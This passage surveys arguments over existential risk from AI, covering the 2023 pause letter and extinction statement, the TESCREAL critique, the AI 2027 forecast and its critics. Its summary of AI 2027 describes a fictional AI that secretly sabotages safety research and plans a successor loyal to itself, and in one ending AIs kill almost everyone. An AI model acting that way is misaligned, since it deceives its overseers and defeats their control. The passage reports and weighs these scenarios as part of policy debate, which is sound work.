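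The outside arguments concerned what the belief does to people. Cegłowski called it a religion for atheists, with a god, a devil, an urgent deadline and a need for money. He complained that believers multiplied enormous numbers by tiny probabilities until no other problem seemed worth working on. MIRI replied that anyone relying on psychology and history would have bet against the Wright brothers. A clown who says that two and two make four is as easy to mock as one who says they make five, so mockery doesn't show which is right. Cegłowski's own opening story supports this point. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which must have sounded mad, and they settled the question by calculation. But nobody could do an equally reliable calculation for superintelligence. Without one, it is reasonable to give some weight to how believers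 look and behave, for the same reasons that judging a claim by its source isn't always a fallacy.

These arguments have been good predictions of how people would behave. In 2022 Bankman-Fried was asked about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and he said he would keep playing. After ten rounds the world would have about one chance in 840 of surviving. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Cegłowski also warned of "AI cosplay", in which people who expect a scheming, all-powerful machine start to behave like one, and his favourite example was Altman. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back in charge within five days. If Cegłowski was right about such people, that is another reason to worry about the machines they are building.

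## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it was marketing

In 2016 Cegłowski could still treat the fear of superintelligence as the odd belief of a small group. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and millions of people began talking to a computer that answered in fluent prose. Eleven weeks after GPT-4's release, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

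### The pause letter

An open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in late March had asked for more than the extinction statement did. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It gave its reasons as questions, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda or automate every job, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than a thousand people signed within days, among them Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. No major laboratory paused, and Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in March. Yudkowsky thought the letter too mild and wrote in *TIME* that governments should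 shut down all large training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered the letter point by point in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that AI's main risks involved misinformation, work and safety, but thought the letter had picked the wrong version of each. Writing propaganda was already cheap, they argued, and the hard part was getting people to see it. They worried more about honest people trusting a program whose output could be false. The news site CNET had used such a program to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

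On jobs, the letter had cited OpenAI's own paper to support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that passing an exam designed for people is weak evidence that a program can do the job. They called the passage criti-hype, Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats the seller's boasts. They were right about GPT-4, but AI has since become so good at programming that the letter's claim now looks premature rather than foolish.

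They had less to say about losing control of civilisation. They accepted that people should think about AI's long-term effects, but complained that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and moved on to security. They warned that someone might hack an AI assistant to steal its owner's data, or write a worm that spread from one assistant to another. Researchers built such a worm in a laboratory within a year. The forecast was good, but it doesn't show that a far more capable system would stay under control.

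Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could work, because language models were much cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and a fairly capable one already ran on a 2020 laptop. This is true of copying an existing model, but being the first to build a more capable one has become more expensive. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Altman, and only a few companies could have afforded to break the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical program.

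### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the most prominent signatories. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month so he could criticise the industry freely.

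The organisers gave reasons for keeping the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. According to the preamble to the centre's *Statement on AI Risk*, people also found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement would create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A researcher may keep her worries private because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. Speaking up becomes much less risky once she sees their names on a list and knows that they can see hers. The organisers were deliberately starting a reputational cascade of the sort Kuran and Sunstein described. In their announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, they said they hoped to move the risk "further into the overton window".

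The word "extinction" probably served the same purpose, since its meaning is clear to most readers. The specialists' term, "existential risk", also covers outcomes such as a permanent tyranny, so newspapers would have had to explain it and signatories could have claimed later that they meant something milder.

In other respects the statement is very cautious. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90. That helps explain why so many people signed, and it also means that nothing that has happened by December 2026 could refute the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May statement, which required no action from them, but had not signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have interrupted their work.

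Politicians took up the statement quickly. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that officials had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement almost word for word to the European Parliament on 13 September, fifteen weeks after it appeared. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, and it left out the word "extinction", apparently because diplomats found it easier to agree on a less exact description of the danger.

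Some critics questioned whether extinction was plausible. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They added that people would have many chances to intervene before machines ran the whole economy.

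Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) replied in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets and talk people into supplying what it lacked. The reply is valid, but it relies mostly on that definition. It describes what a superintelligence could do, while Richards and his colleagues were asking how a machine would get from today's dependence to that kind of power. Their comparison with plants, however, is reassuring only while the dependence lasts, and companies are working hard to automate the jobs that AI still depends on people to do.

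### Whether the warning advertised the product

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors wrote that the picture of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" and lets executives dominate the discussion. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, calling for research on real harms in place of "glorified press releases".

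Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had led to both the investment and the alarm. They are not neutral, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But the dates support their view. Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, four months before the statement.

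Companies could also gain from regulation if they helped write it. Two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Licensing would burden a company backed by Microsoft less than a new competitor, although Altman said that small firms should be exempt. In private, OpenAI had been less keen on rules. In 2022, according to documents *TIME* obtained, it urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as its own as "high risk" under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought strict obligations.

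A 2024 California bill offered a better test of the marketing charge. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and made them liable for some of the damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it could burden the state's AI companies and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

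The centre was therefore fighting two of the companies whose leaders had signed its statement. This counts against the view that the organisers were working for the industry, but it fits a cynical view of the executives, who endorsed a one-sentence statement and then resisted a law that would have given it some force. A sincere executive might also have believed that the danger was real but that this particular bill was bad. Altman, at least, had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and he may have both believed this and found it useful to say.

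AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has a subtler explanation of why companies like to talk about extinction. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) observe in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the risk of extinction doesn't threaten a company's profits in any way that matters to it, because nobody would be left to care about the loss. A lawsuit over a discriminatory hiring program, by contrast, costs money next year. This reasoning holds for the risk itself, but measures to prevent it, such as a six-month pause or a liability law, would also have cost money, and the companies resisted both.

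Industries with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, and Swoboda and colleagues give tobacco and energy as examples. They also cite a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company's agreements with staff discouraged them from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that wanted the public to fear its products would have had little reason to do that, though it might have wanted to choose which fears the public heard about.

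Many of the signatories were academics with no company to promote, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and Hinton gave up a well-paid job. Their agreement is not fully independent, since Russell had been discussing the problem with Bostrom's circle for years. But Hinton said he had changed his mind because of an observation from his own field, that thousands of copies of a digital network can share what each one learns, which brains can't do. The people who dismissed the danger had interests at stake too. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved the attention instead. Meta was giving its models away for anyone to download, a strategy that strict controls would have threatened.

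### Whether it distracted from present harms

Even a sincere warning could do harm by drawing attention away from other problems, such as the wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination that Hanna and Bender listed. In June 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, told a human rights conference that people investing heavily in AI were using talk of extinction as a diversion.

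In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk has this effect on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance, so that they could not tailor them to the results. One group read five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

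The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading no headlines. Capability is on a scale of 1 to 5, and the other measures are on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| AI can cause existential harm | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
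| AI can cause immediate harm | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck, so they applied a stricter standard. Three results in the table meet it: both increases in the belief that AI can cause existential harm, and the +0.18 in Study 1. The +0.18 means that people who had read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms too, rather than being distracted from them.

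Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard. People who had read about extinction thought that bias or misinformation, if it happened, would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in Study 3, with more people and more questions per person, and the effect disappeared. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

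These are good experiments, and they make it hard to argue that frightening headlines distract people from everyday harms. But they measured opinions straight after a few minutes' reading, not after years of coverage. More importantly, participants didn't have to choose between dangers. They could rate two dangers nine out of ten each, whereas a senator with one free afternoon for AI, or a foundation with one budget, has to give one of them less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

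The finding lost some of its qualifications as it spread. Hoes told the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A blogger worried about extinction wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim that such debate distracts from present problems "simply is not true".

The evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, and that President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis in which funding for AI ethics organisations had held up. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers both hiring software and the "systemic risks" of the most powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues concede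 that the Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme dangers, but think this is no stranger than a climate summit concentrating on warming rather than local air pollution.

Loi and colleagues present evidence on the other side. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had given $336 million to AI safety research. It also ran a fellowship that in 2022 placed a specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had gained influence, but to show distraction, one would also need to know what Heinrich's office and the foundation would have done otherwise. The foundation's donors might never have paid for research on biased hiring programs. The charge is more plausible for a senator's time, because it is scarcer, but nobody seems to have measured whether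 attention shifted.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile Torres asked why companies want to build AGI. Their answer was TESCREAL, an acronym Torres coined for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that a Singularity is coming), cosmism (the hope of merging with machines and spreading through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres presented the idea to the public in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the two published their full paper in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it.

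Engineers can test whether a program that reads X-rays does its job safely, because the job is definite. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can make a system safe if it is supposed to do everything, because it has no definite list of uses to test. They then look to history to explain why people want to build such a system anyway.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that a second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and that the seven movements belong to this wave. The movements share members and donors and,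 according to Gebru and Torres, some of the old prejudices. In the 1990s Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. When Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for its language but, Torres says, did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom also raised the possibility, in his writing on existential risk, that less intellectual people would outbreed the rest.

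Gebru and Torres regard the hope that machines will create a paradise and the fear that they will cause an apocalypse as parts of one belief, since both treat AGI as the most important invention in history. The argument applies to the extinction statement because a company that accepts this belief can present itself as humanity's protector. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, charges that the builders of AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for the harm their products already do.

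Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to live for ever or settle the galaxy.

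Torres's definition is open to this complaint. In Truthdig, Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, so the same label applies to 120 different combinations. It covers both a billionaire who wants to upload his mind and a student who gives to malaria charities and worries about her great-grandchildren.

Brennan also argues that the disagreement is really about facts. People who think AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, and people who don't will worry more about something else. Torres can reasonably answer that a community's philosophy affects which facts its members find believable. But whether those beliefs are justified still depends on the evidence, and judging them only by their origins would be the genetic fallacy. Galton also invented statistical regression, which Hoes and Gilardi used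 to analyse their experiments, and nobody thinks this invalidates their results.

Critics can still use an idea's ancestry to decide what to question. The history of IQ testing gives them good reason to ask whether "intelligence" is a single quantity that a machine could have a thousand times more of, as Bostrom's argument about self-improvement more or less assumes. Ancestry can also suggest which prejudices to check for. But the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints calls racism and sexism "widespread" in the movement to build AGI, and quotations from a few famous people can't show how widespread they are.

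The claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI doesn't fit well with the range of companies in it. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Meta pursued AGI while its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction, and the Chinese company DeepSeek pursues it with no known connection to the Extropians. The opening argument about testing is stronger, and it doesn't depend on any link to Galton. Developers' tests before release catch some dangerous abilities, but no series of tests covers everything that hundreds of millions of users will try.

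The acronym is still in use. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists it among the reasons some AI ethics researchers deny that AI alignment is a legitimate subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, adds that members of these movements are building AGI despite fearing an apocalypse, and that the fear makes them want to build it first. Altman wanted someone to beat Google to it in 2015, which fits that description well.

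### Long-term risk without superintelligence

Loi and colleagues write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they agree with longtermists that future people matter. But they object to letting superintelligence dominate the debate when existing systems already need governing.

They object first to the assumption that AGI is coming. Once people take that for granted, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it with human values. Nordmann had made the same complaint about the disappearing "if". The criticism is fair to executives who talk about AGI as though its arrival were certain, but it doesn't fit the pause letter, which raised the question of whether people should build such machines and proposed a way to stop.

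Loi and colleagues' second objection is to the arithmetic. When researchers ask experts for the chance of human-level AI by 2030, they collect opinions, not frequencies like those from repeated coin tosses. Multiplying an opinion by an enormous number of future people produces a figure that looks scientific and outweighs everything else. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is enough, according to Loi and colleagues.

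If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the case for preventing it hardly needs to count future people. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion living people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and any government would act on that. Future people matter to the argument when the chance is tiny. At one in a billion, the average is eight deaths, fewer than in a bad road accident. Adding the 10^58 future people whom Bostrom thought possible raises it to 10^49, more than any present problem could match. Loi and colleagues have a good case against arguments that depend on such numbers. Most people who fear AI say their argument rests on the risk to people alive today, so they need to defend the 1 per cent estimate. The estimate is a matter of judgement, but that doesn't make it too high. Governments judge the chance of a war in much the same way, without a series of identical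 wars to count.

Loi and colleagues also complain that such calculations favour disasters with a short and simple cause. They sketch a slower one, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with the next threat. They think this is about as plausible as a machine takeover, and admit that it would need research to support it. Their scenario is at least as speculative as a takeover, and each extra step makes it less likely.

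They mostly propose practical steps, such as assessing how a system affects people's basic rights and investigating the people who train AI and the towns that house its data centres. During recent elections in Germany and Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation and found that they often failed to recognise regional candidates. This also matters to people worried about extinction, because a company that can't make its safeguards recognise regional candidates may have trouble with harder cases.

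## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

The extinction statement of 2023 gave no date and described no mechanism, so nobody could check it. On 3 April 2025, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast that gave both. It tells the story, almost month by month, of a company that automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. The writers said that dismissing talk of superintelligence as hype would be "a grave mistake" and that they did not want to hype AI themselves.

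Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down. He then founded a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger in the rationalist community, who rewrote the others' material to make it livelier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that another member of the team, Jonas Vollmer, worked for a venture fund that had invested early in Anthropic. A critic could cite Vollmer's job as evidence of a financial motive, but Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares is evidence against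 one.

### The plot and the reasons for having one

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but good enough by early 2026 to speed up its research on better training methods by 50 per cent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. In March the company builds a "superhuman coder" and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and is secretly disloyal. Agent-4 sabotages the safety research most likely to expose it and plans to design a successor that will obey Agent-4 instead of the company. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about this in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

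The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China, and within a few years the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee shuts down Agent-4 and builds systems that people can understand, and humans stay in control, though only a few people have much of that control. The authors, who recommend neither path, wrote the catastrophe first because it seemed to them to follow most naturally, and then looked for a plausible way out.

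Kokotajlo and his coauthors chose a story because they found most claims about the future too vague to argue with. Writing down what happens each month forced them to notice questions they had skipped, as war games do for generals. It would also let people judge years later who had been right, so they gave up the vagueness that protects promises about AGI from being proved wrong. Kokotajlo had already written such a scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports.

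Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but readers tend to feel that the detailed one is more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America. Readers of *AI 2027* can forget that its story depends on an "if", just as readers of Nordmann's speculative ethicists can.

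The title made this worse, because the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought it would probably come later. Both can be true if, for example, 2027 has a 15 per cent chance, every other year has less, and the years after 2027 together have more than half. Few people who saw the title would have guessed this, and the authors did not add a note explaining it until November 2025.

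### From podcasts to the vice president

The *New York Times* covered the scenario on the day it came out, and long podcast interviews followed. Within two weeks, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) brought it to the lawyers and policy staff who follow *Lawfare*. Nearly a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A video retelling later drew millions of views.

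In May, Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States might ever need to pause. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause too. In the ending where everyone dies, OpenBrain's executives give much the same reason for carrying on. The scenario had reached the vice president less than two months after it was published, but there is little sign that it changed his mind about the race it warned against.

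### How the model arrives at a date

Five research supplements accompanied the story, and the one on timing, *Timelines Forecast*, drew the most criticism. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, which they defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, thirty times as fast, and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for each human engineer.

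Lifland and Jurkovic began with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then checks which ones an AI can do. An AI with an 80 per cent "time horizon" of one hour succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person an hour. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and roughly twice as fast from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

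They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tidy tasks were much easier than real ones. They also gave a 40 to 45 per cent chance that the doublings would get faster, each taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. Their main argument for this was that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. The table shows how much this assumption matters, using only their central estimates.

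| | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | about 10 | about 16 |
| Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The two men's disagreement about the finishing line shifts the forecast by more than two years if growth is steady, but by eight months if growth accelerates, because the later doublings then take very little time.

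The full model also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and then shortens the whole timeline on the assumption that AI helps to build the next AI as it improves. A computer repeated the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from the authors' ranges. With either man's estimates, half of the runs reached a superhuman coder by some point in 2027. Neither fully trusted this result. After considering what the model left out, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom the authors had invited to contribute, gave 2033, and *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* sets out their reasons for expecting a longer wait.

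Lifland preferred a second method, which estimates when AI will match the best people on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds a guess at how long each remaining obstacle will take to overcome, such as handling huge programs or working from vague instructions. His median estimate with this method was 2028.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the supplement. He had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

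His best-known objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028 wherever it starts. A Reddit user had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in 2026. Lifland answered that the case for acceleration is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the chance of acceleration. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain the choice of 10 per cent, which the authors agreed was fairly arbitrary.

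titotal then fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few points, the choice of curve decides the answer, and the authors had chosen the curve by judgement. He found the same thing in the second method. The supplement displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it, and ran on dates the forecasters had picked for themselves.

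He also showed that the authors had promoted a graph that did not come from their model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared it online to show how well new AI systems matched the forecast, but it was only a rough illustration and differed from the model's output. This is the clearest case of hype in the affair, because the graph made the forecast appear to have support it lacked. The authors apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, agreed that they should have explained the RE-Bench dates better, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

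In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project maintained that the errors did not make the model bad. They argued that any forecast must rely partly on intuition, because nobody has data on machines that don't exist, and that theirs was the least bad available. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on "shoddy toy models", as he had seen some do. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* accepts much of his technical work but disputes this advice, because somebody choosing a degree in 2025 was relying on some view of AI, with or without a model. titotal's answer was to choose plans that would turn out tolerably under many different futures, which is sensible when such plans exist. His critique shows that the calculations added less to the forecasters' intuitions than they appeared to, but not that 2027 was too early.

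One of his less noticed objections was to a formula that turned out to have a bug. The formula estimated how much AI speeds up research, and when he ran it backwards, it implied that AI had been making research slower in 2022. The authors replied in June that they hadn't had time to examine this part, and that the speed-up seemed reasonable. In December they reported the bug. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the model should have multiplied the pace of research by 1.87, but the code used 3.06. This had made the model's median about nine months earlier.

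### How the dates have moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after comments from another reader, which moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the second. At the end of the year the team replaced the model. The new one predicts when AI will reach a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. Three months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In the summer of 2026 the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

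The authors announced longer timelines in 2025, which is some evidence that they were sincere, since people who only wanted to frighten the public would be unlikely to do that. Their median can also move by more than a year in three months, so it is too unstable for precise planning.

By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating the date, based on task length, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar answers, which somewhat encouraged Kokotajlo. But the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three, and the team admitted that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views.

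### Critics who called it fiction

Other critics objected in general terms. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered it more a work of fiction than of science.

Critics who called the forecast fiction had a point about its form, because the spies, the whistleblower and the tense committee meetings make it memorable without making it any more probable. But the website also gave a task-length trend, a doubling time and a stated chance of acceleration, each of which could be wrong in a specific way. Calling the forecast fiction doesn't identify an error in any of them, so it gives the authors nothing to correct. titotal also called the scenario a short story, but he then checked the numbers, and the authors had to change some of them as a result.

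### The case for AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter. They published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they meant that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet had, and that people would remain in charge of it.

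They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1890s, but many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine. They would have had to rebuild however good the motors were. The delay is longer where mistakes are dangerous. Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, and most cities still don't have them. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this slow spread through the economy as the centre of the disagreement with *AI 2027*.

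Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that intelligence alone gives a machine much power. In their view, power depends on what a system can do in the world, and people decide how much access to give it. They thought computers would do little better than the best humans at tasks such as predicting wars, where the limit is chance rather than intelligence. So they wanted governments to prepare for many kinds of failure, for example by strengthening computer security, instead of planning around one catastrophe. Much of that advice would be good even if their forecast were wrong.

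Bottlenecks slow research as well. If writing code takes half the time in a project and AI does it instantly, the project still takes half as long as before, because somebody has to run the experiments. *AI 2027* allows for this. In the story, OpenBrain's AI coders are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but they speed up progress on training methods only fourfold. The two sides therefore disagree about how much bottlenecks slow research, which nobody has measured well.

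The history of electricity is less reassuring about the danger in the scenario. A motor could not redesign the factory, but an AI that does an engineer's job might do some of the work of adopting AI. Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside the company that built it, where no regulator, hospital or cautious customer can delay its use. AI spread through the leading laboratories' own programming within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI would still have to gain power over everyone outside the laboratory, a step the story covers quickly.

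### What both sides agreed on

Lifland and Kapoor debated in public in May 2025, and that November the two camps published a joint text in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They began by admitting that both works had found far more readers than they expected.

Kapoor and his four co-authors agreed that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal at all. They expected AI to reach top marks on most existing benchmarks by about 2028 without necessarily being able to do people's jobs. They thought that in 2029 it might still fail at some routine tasks and be unfit for work that demands very high reliability. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, that companies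 should be more open about what they are building, and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad.

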